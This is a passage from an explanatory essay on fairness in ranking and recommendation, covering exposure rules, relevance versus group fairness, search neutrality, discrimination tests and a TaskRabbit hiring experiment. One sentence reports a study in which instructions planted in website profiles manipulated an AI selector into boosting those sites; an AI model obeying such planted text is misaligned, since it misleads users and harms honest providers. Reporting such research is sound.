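Critics can object that a rule ignoring groups may mostly help little-known members of the group that already does best. If men make up three quarters of little-known artists, they will get about three quarters of any exposure that goes to little-known artists.

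The reply is that it also matters who gives up the exposure. Suppose women are 26% of little-known artists but 10% of famous ones, and a site moves 100 units of exposure from famous artists to little-known ones. Women receive 26 units and give up 10, so they gain 16 overall even though most of the artists who benefit are men.

Giving more weight to the least-seen providers can reduce women's exposure. In Ferraro and colleagues' Last.fm data, women were a minority of artists but had most of the biggest hits, so moving exposure from those hits to the least-seen artists would probably have reduced women's share of exposure.

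*Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) shows that inequality across a population and inequality between groups can also change independently. In its example of six people in two groups, transfers within each group lower the Gini index from 0.25 to 0.21 but leave the gap between the groups unchanged.

Ghosh and colleagues then looked for a link in practice, using likes and retweets in 2021 for about 174,600 Twitter users whose accounts had a match in US voter records. On days when engagement was more unequal between individuals, average gaps by gender, race and age also tended to be larger, with correlations of up to 0.61, and up to 0.78 for combinations such as race and gender. They therefore recommend measures such as the Gini index as a possible substitute when a site has no data on groups.

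This is fairly weak support for a rule that ignores groups. A few viral posts could raise both inequality between individuals and the gaps between groups on the same day. The measure of average gaps also grows when everyone gets more likes, even if each group's share stays the same. A measure based on the ratio between the lowest and highest groups avoids that problem, but its correlations with overall inequality were weaker. The study also covers engagement rather than exposure, and nobody changed the ranking to see whether group gaps would shrink.

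A site that knows providers' groups can apply the welfare function to groups instead of individuals, as Do and colleagues suggest. Their version uses each group's total exposure, which pushes a small group towards the same total as a large one. If women were 23% of artists, equal totals would give the average woman more than three times the exposure of the average man. Group averages would avoid this. With either version, a few famous members could still get most of their group's exposure. Do and colleagues leave open how to combine fairness between groups with fairness within them.

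## The view that relevance alone should decide, and what users lose otherwise

Every remedy so far except correcting the scores gives users a different list from the one predicted to serve them best. Critics object that users come to a site for help and that providers have no claim on the order of the results.

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann makes this case in *What to Do About Google?*, a column for Communications of the ACM. It compares three views of a search engine. A conduit, like a telephone network, carries other people's messages and owes them equal treatment. An editor decides what to publish. An advisor, like a hotel concierge, owes loyalty to the person asking. Grimmelmann sides with users because finding anything is hard now that the internet has made it easy to address the world. A law that put a celebrated French restaurant first would not help someone who wants a grilled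 cheese sandwich. But an advisor also has duties, and he considers it a form of deception for a search engine to put its own pages above ones it knows users prefer.

Goldman, in *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism* (2006), calls search engine bias a beneficial result of serving users. Goldman also expected personalised search to end the winner-take-all effect of top places, since different people would see different results at the top.

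A related argument concerns fairness to individuals. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), which is mainly about lending and bail, argues that it is often best to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks alike, whatever their group. Forcing error rates to match across groups can mean treating some low-risk people as high-risk. In a ranking, an applicant might similarly object to losing a place to someone with a lower score. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) adds that such applicants may accept a rule for groups and still resent being the only ones it moves down. In its example, a lottery over several valid rankings reduces the worst average loss from 2 places to 0.75.

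But the lending principle is hard to apply to rankings. A bank can lend to everyone below a certain level of risk, so two applicants with a 0.80 and a 0.77 chance of repaying can both get loans. A ranking has only one first place. Sorting the six applicants for the engineering job by score gives the man who scores 0.80 more than twice the exposure of the woman who scores 0.77, so similar people are not treated alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel also allow decisions to take group membership into account. They think an accurate estimate may need to use gender, and that different standards for different groups can be justified where a decision has wider effects, such as the benefits of a diverse student body.

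### Search neutrality

Some providers have asked for ranking by relevance alone to protect themselves. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) gives the example of Foundem, a British price-comparison site founded by Adam and Shivaun Raff. On June 26, 2006, a change to Google's algorithm dropped the site from the top three results to the 70s, although it still ranked near the top on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engines. The Raffs started a movement for "search neutrality", the principle that search engines should have no editorial policy except to return comprehensive, impartial results based solely on relevance. That principle would rule out a ranking bonus for women or little-known sellers as well as one for Google's own shopping service.

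Google has stated much the same aim. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the US Congress in 2018 that giving users the most relevant information was "our true north". Google's *Search ranking is based on many things, British politics isn’t one* argues that distorting results for political purposes would undermine users' trust and hurt the company's business.

Grimmelmann and Goldman also want search engines to serve users, but they oppose making neutrality a legal duty. On the blog Laboratorium (2011), Grimmelmann counts eight meanings of "neutrality" and finds none workable. For example, treating all websites equally would defeat the purpose of searching, and a duty to be relevant would be too vague for a regulator to enforce. *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, the book chapter that the post introduces, argues that search always involves guessing what different users want and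 that the proposed rules would probably make results "spammier".

### Copies and other manipulation

A practical reason to be wary of exposure rules is that they can reward spam. In an example from Patro and colleagues, providers A and B each have two equally relevant items, and a site recommends one item at a time. If the site gives all four items equal exposure, each provider gets half. When A adds a copy of one of its items, each of the five items gets 20%, so A's share rises to 60% and B's falls to 40%.

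A site that sorted by score and broke ties at random would have the same problem in this example. But if A's work is less relevant, with one item scoring 0.4 against 0.6 for B's, sorting always recommends B, however many copies A makes. Proportional exposure gives A 40% of the exposure, rising to 57% with one copy and 67% with two. A job applicant could gain exposure the same way by creating a second profile.

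Allocating exposure to providers instead of items defends against copying only if the site can tell when two accounts belong to the same person. Shin, Lee and Ok (2021), in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, consider a site that tries out items to learn which ones users like. Each copy gets its own trials, so a provider can gain exposure by copying an item. With a standard algorithm, the value lost compared with always showing the best item can grow in proportion to time. Shin, Lee and Ok designed an algorithm that removes the incentive to copy, and its loss grows only with the logarithm of time.

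Rules that give people the benefit of the doubt can also reward those who withhold information. Patro and colleagues give the example of colleges that make test scores optional to help students who have no access to the test. Students who took it and did badly can then withhold their scores.

However, providers also manipulate relevance rankings, using fake reviews, fake clicks and networks of bots. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026) tested a system in which an AI chose among 100 websites using short profiles, ten of which could change. When the platform took no action, putting instructions to the AI in those ten profiles raised the websites' exposure to 2.38 times the study's baseline and lowered a scaled version of DCG by six points. The danger of manipulation is therefore a good argument against allocating exposure item by item, but a weaker argument for letting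 relevance alone decide.

### Choosing what counts as relevant

Phillips-Brown argues that search neutrality is impossible because relevance has several dimensions. For someone who searches for "hurricane", one page may explain in detail how hurricanes form, while another says less about that but covers Hurricane Katrina, which more people discuss. Which page is more relevant depends on how much weight popularity gets, and the idea of relevance does not determine that weight. If businesses run by Black people tend to be less popular, giving popularity a high weight will lower them in the results.

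The same choice arises in hiring. Suppose a site scores a woman 0.9 for skill and 0.6 for how likely she is to answer a recruiter, and a man 0.8 for both. If the two qualities count equally, he leads by 0.80 to 0.75. If skill counts for three quarters of the score, she leads by 0.825 to 0.80. Someone at the site has to choose the weights, and the choice affects providers even if nobody considered them.

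One answer is that the user's purpose determines the weights. A recruiter who must fill a vacancy by Friday cares a lot about quick replies. Phillips-Brown accepts this for some searches but not for exploratory ones, such as a curious child's search about hurricanes. The argument is therefore stronger for news and music than for a recruiter's search with a clear brief.

It also weakens the Raffs' position more than Grimmelmann's or Goldman's. Goldman writes in InformIT's version of the essay that choosing and weighting the factors in a ranking is an editorial judgement, and Grimmelmann accepts that search is subjective. Both can reply that a site should make these choices for its users' benefit. Phillips-Brown also distinguishes between values that decide what relevance leaves open and values that override relevance. Raising an unsuitable applicant overrides relevance, but raising a woman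 who is as relevant as the man ranked above her does not.

Loyalty to users is also a reason to worry about prejudiced scores. Three prejudiced employers cut the woman's score from 0.80 to 0.77, which puts her below a man with 0.78. But 79% of the other 97 employers (77 of them) find her suitable. If the man suits 78% of them too, the site shows all 97 the weaker candidate first because of the three prejudiced employers.

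Goldman hoped that personalisation would prevent this kind of problem by giving each user a suitable list. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, offer some evidence on whether it ends the winner-take-all effect. They built a prototype that recommends one new computer science paper to each researcher, based on the researcher's own past papers. Even with as many readers as papers, more than 47% of papers had almost no chance of reaching anyone. Much of this neglect comes from showing each reader only one paper, rather than from personalisation itself. If each reader's favourite were chosen at random, about 37% of papers would still be nobody's favourite.

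### What equal exposure costs when scores differ

For the six applicants with nearly equal scores, equal exposure costs employers only 0.4% of DCG. A critic can fairly say that the example is chosen to make fairness cheap. The loss is far larger in Singh and Joachims' other case, where the men score 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. With the men on top, the list has a DCG of

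0.82 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.63 + 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.03 × 0.43 + 0.02 × 0.39 + 0.01 × 0.36 = 1.755

Under equal exposure, men and women again alternate, so the best man and the best woman share the first two places, for an average weight of 0.82 each. The next pair get 0.47 each and the last pair 0.37. The DCG is

(0.82 + 0.03) × 0.82 + (0.81 + 0.02) × 0.47 + (0.80 + 0.01) × 0.37 = 1.380

using unrounded weights. Employers lose 21.4%, or slightly more than a fifth. The same calculation for smaller gaps shows how the cost grows.

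| Women's scores | DCG, sorted | DCG, equal exposure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 | 2.647 | 2.636 | 0.4% |
| 0.72, 0.71, 0.70 | 2.565 | 2.520 | 1.7% |
| 0.62, 0.61, 0.60 | 2.448 | 2.355 | 3.8% |
| 0.42, 0.41, 0.40 | 2.213 | 2.025 | 8.5% |
| 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 1.755 | 1.380 | 21.4% |

The loss can be much larger than a fifth. Singh and Joachims point out that if all the relevant items are in one group, the list's value approaches zero as the other group grows. With three suitable men and 97 women who are entirely unsuitable, employers would lose about 70% of DCG under equal exposure.

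Few people would defend equal exposure in that case. A site can avoid most of the problem by applying the rule only to applicants who meet the employer's basic requirements, as LinkedIn did when it set its targets. It could also use proportional exposure, which would leave the men on top in the 0.82 and 0.03 example. Guaranteed places have a similar weakness if a site fills them carelessly. Ekstrand and colleagues note that a site can meet a target for a group's share of the list with irrelevant items, which users will probably ignore. Employers then get a worse list, and the group benefits little.

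### When users want different things

These calculations give every employer the same scores. On a site that personalises its lists, helping a provider may cost nothing, because the site can show the provider's work to the people who like it. Greenwood and colleagues studied when this is possible. Their model recommends one item to each user and measures:

- a user's benefit, as a fraction of what the user's favourite item would give
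- an item's benefit, as a fraction of what it would get if the site showed it to everyone

The site finds the highest minimum benefit it can guarantee every item. It then chooses how much of that maximum to guarantee and, while keeping that guarantee, does the best it can for the worst-off user.

Suppose each listener has a 90% chance of liking one of two songs and a 10% chance of liking the other. Under the strictest guarantee, the outcome depends on how much listeners agree on which song they prefer.

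| Listeners who prefer A | Minimum benefit for each song | Loss for the worst-off listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | None |
| 75% | 0.79 | 16% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 44% |

Suppose a music site must play two songs, A and B, equally often. If half the users prefer each song, everyone can hear their favourite, but if everyone prefers A, the site has to play B half the time to people who probably won't like it. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, in a population with two opposite tastes, such a rule harms users more as one taste becomes more dominant. They advise against imposing these rules separately within small parts of a market, where users are more alike. A jazz service may therefore harm users less by balancing exposure among all its artists than by balancing it separately for fans of each style.

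The result also depends on a demanding idea of fairness. In the last row, B gets as much exposure as A although it appeals to a ninth as many people. Listeners would lose less under a rule closer to proportional exposure.

The burden may fall on users whose tastes the site doesn't know. Suppose rock fans have a 90% chance of liking song A, 20% for B and 10% for C, while folk fans have 10%, 20% and 90%. A fifth of listeners are new, so the site estimates their chances as the average of the two groups, which is 50%, 20% and 50%. B needs more listeners, and the site sends it to all the new ones because this seems to lower their chance of liking the song by only 30 points, compared with 70 for a known fan. But each new listener is either a rock fan or a folk fan, and B gives them only 22% of the benefit of their favourite. Guessing between A and C would have given them 56% on average.

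Greenwood and colleagues prove that this loss can be almost total in the worst case, even if the site tries to protect its worst-off user. They also cite Farastu and others, who warn that if flexible users bear the loss, people have a reason to pretend their tastes are rigid.

Their test on real papers is more encouraging. They estimated researchers' interests from papers written before 2020 and used the estimates to recommend papers from 2020. In each of ten runs, they drew 200 papers and 500 researchers. The site could guarantee papers up to 90% of the maximum possible benefit with a fairly small loss to the worst-off researcher, but the loss grew steeply beyond that. The loss was larger when the researchers had similar interests.

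To imitate new users, the team hid the histories of a tenth of the researchers. These researchers got poor recommendations even without the fairness rule, and on average the rule did not increase the loss from misjudging their interests, so the theoretical danger did not appear in this test. However, the team treated similarity between texts as a reader's true interest, and in a check against later citations, the similarity measure they used explained only about 9% of the variation. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the shape of the trade-off than about how much real readers would lose.

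### Live tests

A live test can measure real losses because users respond to the changed list. LinkedIn found no significant change in recruiters' messages or positive replies when it balanced men and women. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* describes a test of several months on a film streaming site, where re-ranking films by popularity led users to watch more varied films and did not reduce click-through rates. Pinterest also deployed a method that shows a wider range of skin tones in search results, related products and new users' feeds, according to *Representation Online Matters* (2023). But that method diversifies the people in the pictures, who may not be the providers.

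Platforms can limit what users lose by choosing who sees the extra items. *Bypassing the Popularity Bias* (2024) describes a recommender that shows little-known items only to frequent visitors with long histories. This avoids the risk, in Greenwood and colleagues' theory, that new users are shown the items nobody else wants.

Most live tests give half the users a new ranking and compare them with the rest. This misses effects on providers, because both groups still see the same providers. If the new ranking encourages an artist to keep recording, listeners in both groups benefit and the comparison shows no difference. The short-video platform Kwai has tried to solve this by splitting creators as well as users. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes Kwai's test of a system that sends each new video to 200 suitable users. Creators upload over four million videos a day, so the system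 would use about eight views a day from each of Kwai's roughly 100 million users.

Splitting creators between the two halves of a test also leaves each user with fewer videos to choose from. If relevance is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten videos scores 0.91 on average and the best of five only 0.83. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) shows that, in its model, creators' average engagement falls by the same proportion as viewers'. Users and creators in both halves are therefore worse off than on the full platform, and a fairness rule that reduces relevance only slightly in a small market may reduce it by a different amount in a large one.

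### Why offline losses can mislead

Because live tests are expensive and risky, most published estimates of what users lose come from offline tests, which score a new ranking against old clicks or ratings. Those records reflect what the old ranking showed. *Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm* (2015) found this problem at the professional network Viadeo, where two recommendation campaigns had changed which skills users added to their profiles. The campaigns distorted later offline scores, and reweighting the recorded items reduced the distortion.

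The error can make fairness seem to hurt users when it doesn't. In the example of two equally appealing artists, a site that has always put A first has 63 clicks on B for every 100 on A. If it treats these as relevance scores of 0.63 for B and 1 for A, putting B first appears to lower DCG by 10%, from 1.40 to 1.26. In a live test, listeners would lose nothing, because both artists appeal to them equally.

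Offline tests can also underestimate how much users lose when a system promotes fairness, for instance by leaving out users who give up on a site after a few bad lists. Patro and colleagues note that offline results don't always predict live ones. Correcting past clicks for where items appeared in the list helps, but not with items that users never had a chance to see.

Live tests remove that problem, but if they measure users' benefit by clicks, they still count prejudice as preference.

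## Are lower relevance scores errors or real differences?

Suppose a job site gives women lower average relevance scores than men for engineering jobs. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **The scores misstate the women.** Perhaps the model has seen few women's careers, or referees described women less warmly than equally good men.
- **The scores correctly predict employers who are themselves prejudiced.** The women would do the job as well as the men, but some employers won't consider them.
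- **The scores reflect a real difference that earlier injustice produced.** If employers kept turning women away from junior posts, the women may now have less experience and do the job less well.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish inequalities that arise before a measurement from bias in the measurement itself. They call the first "life's bias", which includes differences in schooling that lead people with the same potential to develop different abilities. Measurement bias then makes the gap between groups look larger than it is. In an example they take from Reuben Binns, women have worse records of repaying loans. This would be measurement bias if lenders let men pay late without recording it against them, and life's bias if more women were single parents and found loans harder to repay.

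Scores lowered by employers' prejudice are harder to classify. The score of 0.77 in the earlier example accurately predicts employers' choices but understates how well the applicant would do the job. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the score is an error.

### Two worldviews

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) argues that every fairness rule relies on assumptions about qualities that nobody can observe directly. For example, a college may want determined students, but it sees only their answers to a survey. The paper describes two opposing assumptions, which it calls worldviews.

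Under the "what you see is what you get" assumption, scores closely reflect the underlying qualities, so a gap between groups' scores means the groups really differ in those qualities. Under the "we're all equal" assumption, the groups have nearly the same underlying qualities, so any large gap in scores must come from measurement error.

"We're all equal" can also be a moral position that decisions should treat groups as equal even if they differ today, because people did not choose their circumstances, such as the quality of their local school. Friedler and colleagues combine the two readings because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck and colleagues object that this confuses measurement bias with "life's bias", meaning real differences that come from unequal circumstances. The distinction matters to users because equal exposure gives them a less relevant list if the groups only ought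 to be equal, but reduces relevance little or not at all if the groups really are equal.

Proportional exposure and sorting by score both treat scores as accurate. Equal exposure and guaranteed places in proportion to a group's share of the pool both assume that groups are equally relevant, whatever their scores. Celis and colleagues say they assume that scores are systematically wrong, so their theorems can't be evidence of such errors. Correcting the scores requires an estimate of the error, but doesn't require groups to be equal. Giving priority to the least-seen providers requires no view on why their scores are low.

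Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that the important difference in this disagreement is between worldviews, not between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. Someone who trusts the scores can still use a group measure, such as equal calibration.

Friedler and colleagues show that a rule suited to one worldview can be unfair under the other. If the scores are accurate, equalizing outcomes across groups treats similar people differently. If bias has widened the gap between groups' scores, following the scores carries that bias into the decisions. Equal outcomes can also be unfair when bias has only exaggerated a real difference, because more able members of one group lose out to less able members of the other.

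### What a wrong assumption costs

In the earlier example of six candidates, prejudice had reduced the women's scores by 40%, and guaranteeing women half the places restored the true order. If the women's scores of 5.4, 4.2 and 3.0 are accurate, the rule produces the same list, but the woman in second place has a true relevance of 5.4 instead of 9.

| Women's scores | DCG of top three, sorted by score | DCG with the guarantee | Change |
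|---|---|---|---|
| 40% too low | 18.05 | 19.68 | +9.0% |
| Accurate | 18.05 | 17.41 | −3.5% |

The possible gain of 1.63 is about two and a half times the possible loss of 0.64, so the guarantee improves the list on average if the site thinks there is more than a 28% chance that prejudice has lowered the scores this much. The threshold differs in other examples, but a site doesn't always need to be sure of prejudice before a guarantee makes sense.

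The truth may also lie between the two rows. If the best woman's latent relevance is 6.4, users do equally well with or without the guarantee. The guarantee therefore helps users if prejudice explains more than about 28% of the difference between 5.4 and 9.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, think that neither worldview is likely to hold exactly in practice. They propose choosing a number *α*, the share of the observed gap that is real, and then requiring:

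gap in outcomes ≤ *α* × gap in the observed data

Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women appear qualified, and half of this gap is real. The rule then allows the shares of men and women selected to differ by up to 10 percentage points. A site that wrongly treats the whole gap as real would allow a difference of 20 points. One that treats none of it as real would select equal shares, so its decisions could be right for at most 95% of people, averaged over the two groups. The rule makes the site state its assumption, but it still needs evidence to choose *α*.

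### Swapping names on identical items

Name swapping is a good way to find prejudice among users, because only the name can explain a consistent difference in how they respond. It can also show whether prejudice varies from user to user. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* found no significant average gap between men and women in its experiment with 83,000 job applications. But the gap varied between firms, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, because some favoured men and others favoured women. A site that measured only the average gap would miss prejudice that differs in direction between users.

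The test's main weakness, as in the audits of language models, is that it misses any disadvantage that shows in the résumé. In the terms of *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), it detects unequal treatment of people with the same signals, but not of people of the same underlying type. In the American case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a company required a high school diploma for internal transfers. It treated Black and white employees with the same education alike, so swapping names would not have revealed any discrimination. The Supreme Court still found the policy discriminatory, because the diploma was unrelated to the ability to do the jobs and discrimination in schools had left fewer Black employees with diplomas.

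Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, extended the test to include an earlier stage of discrimination. They had a language model write recommendation letters for résumés with men's and women's names. Hiring managers then judged three sets of applications: men with letters written for men, women with those same letters, and women with letters written for women. Changing only the name made no significant difference. When the letters differed too, managers assigned the men a 21% higher wage. Earlier research had found that real letters for similarly qualified men and women also differed in wording.

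In another experiment, Bohren and colleagues applied for jobs at car-industry firms. Among applicants with no experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names. Among applicants with one previous job, the gap was 4 points. But a previous job raised the chance of a callback by 10 points overall, and discrimination in the first round, when no one had experience, made Black applicants less likely to have a previous job in the second. The researchers estimate that this indirect effect made up about half of the total discrimination in the second round.

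Even this extended test doesn't show whether a lower score is an error. If a first job makes someone a better worker, discrimination has produced a real difference. If the job only shows employers an ability the person already had, a score that depends on having had one understates the ability of applicants who never got the chance. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how well people perform once hired.

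On a live site, a copied profile also starts without the original's clicks and ratings, so a name-swapping test can miss any prejudice reflected in them.

### Comparing later performance

Another test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1957, looks at results. If a lender holds one group to a higher standard, the members of that group who do get loans should repay more reliably. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, adapt the idea to rankings. In an unbiased ranking, for any two neighbouring places and any combination of groups in them:

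average performance in the higher place ≥ average performance in the lower place

Among the six candidates sorted by score, the man with a score of 6 ranks directly above the woman with 5.4. If prejudice lowered her score, her performance will be worth 9, and comparing the two candidates will reveal the error. If her score is accurate, the ranking passes the test.

Roth and colleagues applied the test to a since-retired version of InstaJobs, a LinkedIn algorithm that notified members about vacancies. For each of about 193,000 jobs, they ranked up to 11 candidates by score. When a woman ranked directly above a man, the man had better results on average at all ten pairs of adjacent ranks, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. The scores therefore undervalued men on the outcome that the algorithm was designed to predict.

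But that measure combined whether someone applied for the job with whether the application got a recruiter's attention. Men may have been more likely to apply, or recruiters may have favoured them, and neither would mean that men did the job better. The test's most serious weakness is that the outcomes it relies on may not reflect how well people did the job. If a supervisor undervalues women's work by the same 40%, the woman's performance of 9 is recorded as 5.4, and the prejudiced ranking passes the test.

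The test can also miss slight prejudice, because the higher-ranked of two candidates should be somewhat better anyway. If the relevance of nine candidates is spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbours differ by 0.1 on average, so the test may miss prejudice that lowers scores by less than this. With 99 candidates, the average difference is only 0.01.

Passing the test is weak evidence of fairness. Roth and colleagues prove that an unbiased decision-maker with suitable extra information could have produced any pattern of results that passes. People who never got the notification or the job also have no results to test. If earlier injustice has worsened a group's performance, accurate low scores will pass, as they should in a test of prediction.

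### Randomising exposure

If the test measures results by clicks, it has to adjust for position bias. Roth and colleagues suggest measuring this bias by randomising the order of a list. Randomised exposure can also show whether a provider's low score comes from poor placement in the past, and it provides data on people few users have seen.

Random order does not remove users' prejudice. In the earlier example of two equally appealing artists, it would raise B's clicks from 57 to 90 for every 100 on A. Hiding names and photos as well would raise her clicks to 100. Together, the two experiments show how much of the gap came from placement and how much from prejudice.

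If B still got only 90 clicks with her name hidden, listeners might really like her music less. But the experiment wouldn't show whether she had been denied the training or studio time that A had. To learn that, researchers would have to study her earlier opportunities, as Bohren and colleagues did with first jobs. Users would also get worse lists while the experiment ran.

### The remedies compared

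| Remedy | Score misstates the person | Score predicts prejudiced users | Earlier injustice produced a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by score | Turns the error into lost exposure | Passes on the prejudice | Gives users the most relevant list but passes on the disadvantage |
| Correct the score | Fixes the problem if the site can measure the error | Works only with an estimate of the prejudice | Changes nothing, because the score is accurate |
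| Guarantee places | Can restore the true order | Can restore the true order, but some users may still refuse | Offsets some of the disadvantage at a cost to users |
| Proportional exposure | Limits the loss to the size of the error | Limits the loss to the size of the prejudice | Gives exposure in line with current relevance |
| Equal exposure | Closes the gap in exposure and may improve the list | Closes the gap in exposure, but some users may still refuse | Closes the gap in exposure at a cost that grows with the difference |
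| Priority for the least-seen | Helps those whom the error left with little exposure | Helps those whom prejudice left with little exposure | Helps those with little exposure at some cost to users |

When the difference is real, the right remedy depends on both the evidence and which principle of fair distribution one accepts. Ekstrand and colleagues list several. Two of them, rewarding contribution and giving goods to those who can make best use of them, favour following the scores. Another, compensating people who face higher costs, favours extra exposure for the group that suffered the injustice.

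In an earlier version of their paper, Bohren and colleagues told hiring managers that discrimination had left Black applicants with less work experience. The managers still rated résumés with Black names and less experience about 20% of a standard deviation lower than résumés with white names and more experience. Almost all of the gap came from the difference in experience, so telling the managers about past discrimination did not remove its effects.

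Hertweck and colleagues argue that injustice alone doesn't settle whether groups should get equal outcomes. In one of their imagined cases, poverty forces one group to live near polluting factories, and more of its babies develop a serious illness. A treatment cures the illness but causes migraines. Treating both groups at the same rate would harm some babies without helping any, even though the difference in illness is unjust. The closest equivalent in a ranking is showing airlines an unlicensed pilot. Most exposure is unlike the treatment, because almost any provider can benefit from being seen.

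Hertweck and colleagues' other case is closer to exposure. After a flood, rescue drones save the most lives if they go to the crowded city, where most of one group lives. The other group lives mainly in the suburbs and is much less likely to be rescued. They think the suburban group should have a better chance even if no injustice led its members to live there. Someone who wants to give priority to the least-seen artists could similarly argue that the artists' claim to exposure doesn't depend on why their scores are low.

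### Fields with and without a standard of merit

Hiring has the most usable tests. Researchers can swap names on applications, and employers can check how well people do the job. The best measures of job performance, such as the number of tasks someone completes correctly, don't depend on a supervisor's opinion. But they cover only the people an employer hired, and they suit some jobs better than others.

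Music and journalism have no agreed measure of merit to check relevance scores against. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* notes that objective relevance scores may not exist, because relevance depends on point of view. A music site has no measure of performance beyond listeners' enjoyment. A news site could count corrections to compare journalists' accuracy, but that wouldn't settle whether a careful report on a town's budget deserves as much attention as a popular celebrity story. The site has to decide what counts as merit before it can call a journalist's score too low.

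## Does more exposure lead to more jobs, sales and listeners?

Fair-exposure methods change how much attention providers get, but a job applicant wants a job and a seller wants sales. Patro and colleagues criticise the field for treating exposure as a substitute for these benefits. The relation between the two is roughly:

benefit = exposure × chance that a viewer chooses the provider × value of being chosen

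A rule for exposure controls only the first term. The other two can differ between providers who get exactly the same attention.

### Equal exposure with unequal benefits

Equal exposure can still lead to unequal attention if users discriminate. In an example from Patro and colleagues, two employers each see a list of three workers. The first place gets 60% of an employer's attention, the second 30% and the third 10%. One employer sees a worker from a "red" group followed by two from a "blue" group, and the other sees a blue worker followed by two red ones. If each employer's attention counts as one unit, each group gets one unit of exposure. But the second employer refuses to consider blue workers, so the two red workers on that list get the attention that would normally go to the first and second places. Red workers end up with 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5 units of useful attention, and blue workers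 with 0.4.

The site could make the useful attention equal by showing only blue workers to the fair employer and only red workers to the prejudiced one. But that would help the prejudiced employer discriminate.

The value of exposure also depends on when it comes. Suppose two news agencies publish equally good articles about the same event. Agency A's article gets 60% of readers' attention in the first hour and 40% in the second, while B's gets 40% and then 60%. Their totals are equal, which satisfies amortised fairness. But if readers' interest in the event halves after the first hour, A's exposure is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and B's is worth 0.7. Similarly, a job candidate gains nothing from exposure after the employer has filled the vacancy. Patro and colleagues suggest giving more weight to exposure at times when it is worth more.

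Attention can also spill over between items. In another of their examples, a shop recommends five products equally often, but a fifth of the people who open a product's page move on to the "similar items" shown there. Two products each appear on all four other pages and get 24% of the exposure each, while one that appears on none gets 16%.

Early exposure can be worth more than the same amount later, because it brings the clicks that raise future scores. A site that makes up for missed exposure with an equal amount later may therefore give too little. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* used simulations to test a remedy in which the platform has users compare new items in pairs in a set order. This made outcomes fairer for creators without reducing user satisfaction, but it helped less when the platform's existing data were more biased.

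### An experiment with TaskRabbit's rankings

Sühr and colleagues asked 1,079 people to act as employers and choose workers from TaskRabbit. The researchers searched the site for help with shopping, event staffing and moving, and varied the location until they had three lists, each with seven men and three women and with most of the women in the bottom half. This selection left room for a fair ranking to help, but it also means the lists don't represent typical searches.

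The team kept each worker's number of completed tasks, share of positive reviews and reliability score. They replaced the names with common white American ones and left out prices and written reviews. Each participant saw all three lists, each paired at random with one of the three jobs, and picked four workers in order of preference. All ten workers fitted on one page. The team told participants that an algorithm had ranked the workers partly by their chances of getting hired and doing the job well.

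Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own order and some saw a random one. Others saw the order produced by Det-Greedy, the method LinkedIn used to keep each group close to its target share at every point in a list. The target for women was 42%, their share of workers on TaskRabbit. With that target, Det-Greedy put the three women in places 2, 4 and 6.

| Job | Choices counted | Women's share, TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Det-Greedy |
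|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | First | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving | All four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | First | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing | All four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | First | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping | All four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The fair ranking affected first choices much more than it affected all four choices combined. For moving jobs, women's share of first choices rose by 17 percentage points, but their share of all four rose by only five. Someone picking four workers out of ten will probably consider most of the list, so a woman near the bottom still has a reasonable chance of being picked third or fourth. The larger gain is the relevant one when a customer needs only one mover, while the smaller gain is a better guide when a recruiter invites several people to interview.

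The increases in how often women were chosen don't match the increase in their exposure. With DCG's weights, women had about 21% of the exposure in TaskRabbit's order and 31% with Det-Greedy, an increase of nearly half. Their share of first choices rose by 34% to 169%, depending on the job, and their share of all four choices rose by 8% to 22%.

Much of the improvement came from dropping TaskRabbit's order. For moving jobs, random order alone raised women's share of first choices from 10.3% to 22.0%, two-thirds of the gain from Det-Greedy.

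### Where the fair ranking did little

The effect also depended on what employers could see about the workers. The next table shows women's share of all four choices, averaged over the three jobs.

| List | Workers' records | Women's places on TaskRabbit | Women's share, TaskRabbit's order | Det-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men had completed many more tasks | 4, 7, 10 | 18.2% | 22.4% |
| 2 | Women had somewhat better records | 6, 8, 10 | 45.8% | 47.0% |
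| 3 | Men and women had similar records | 8, 9, 10 | 17.7% | 24.4% |

The fair ranking helped most with the third list, where nobody had completed more than two tasks and employers had little besides the order to base their choice on. In the first list, the top man had completed 634 tasks and the three women 41, 141 and 7, so employers could still see the difference after the women were moved up.

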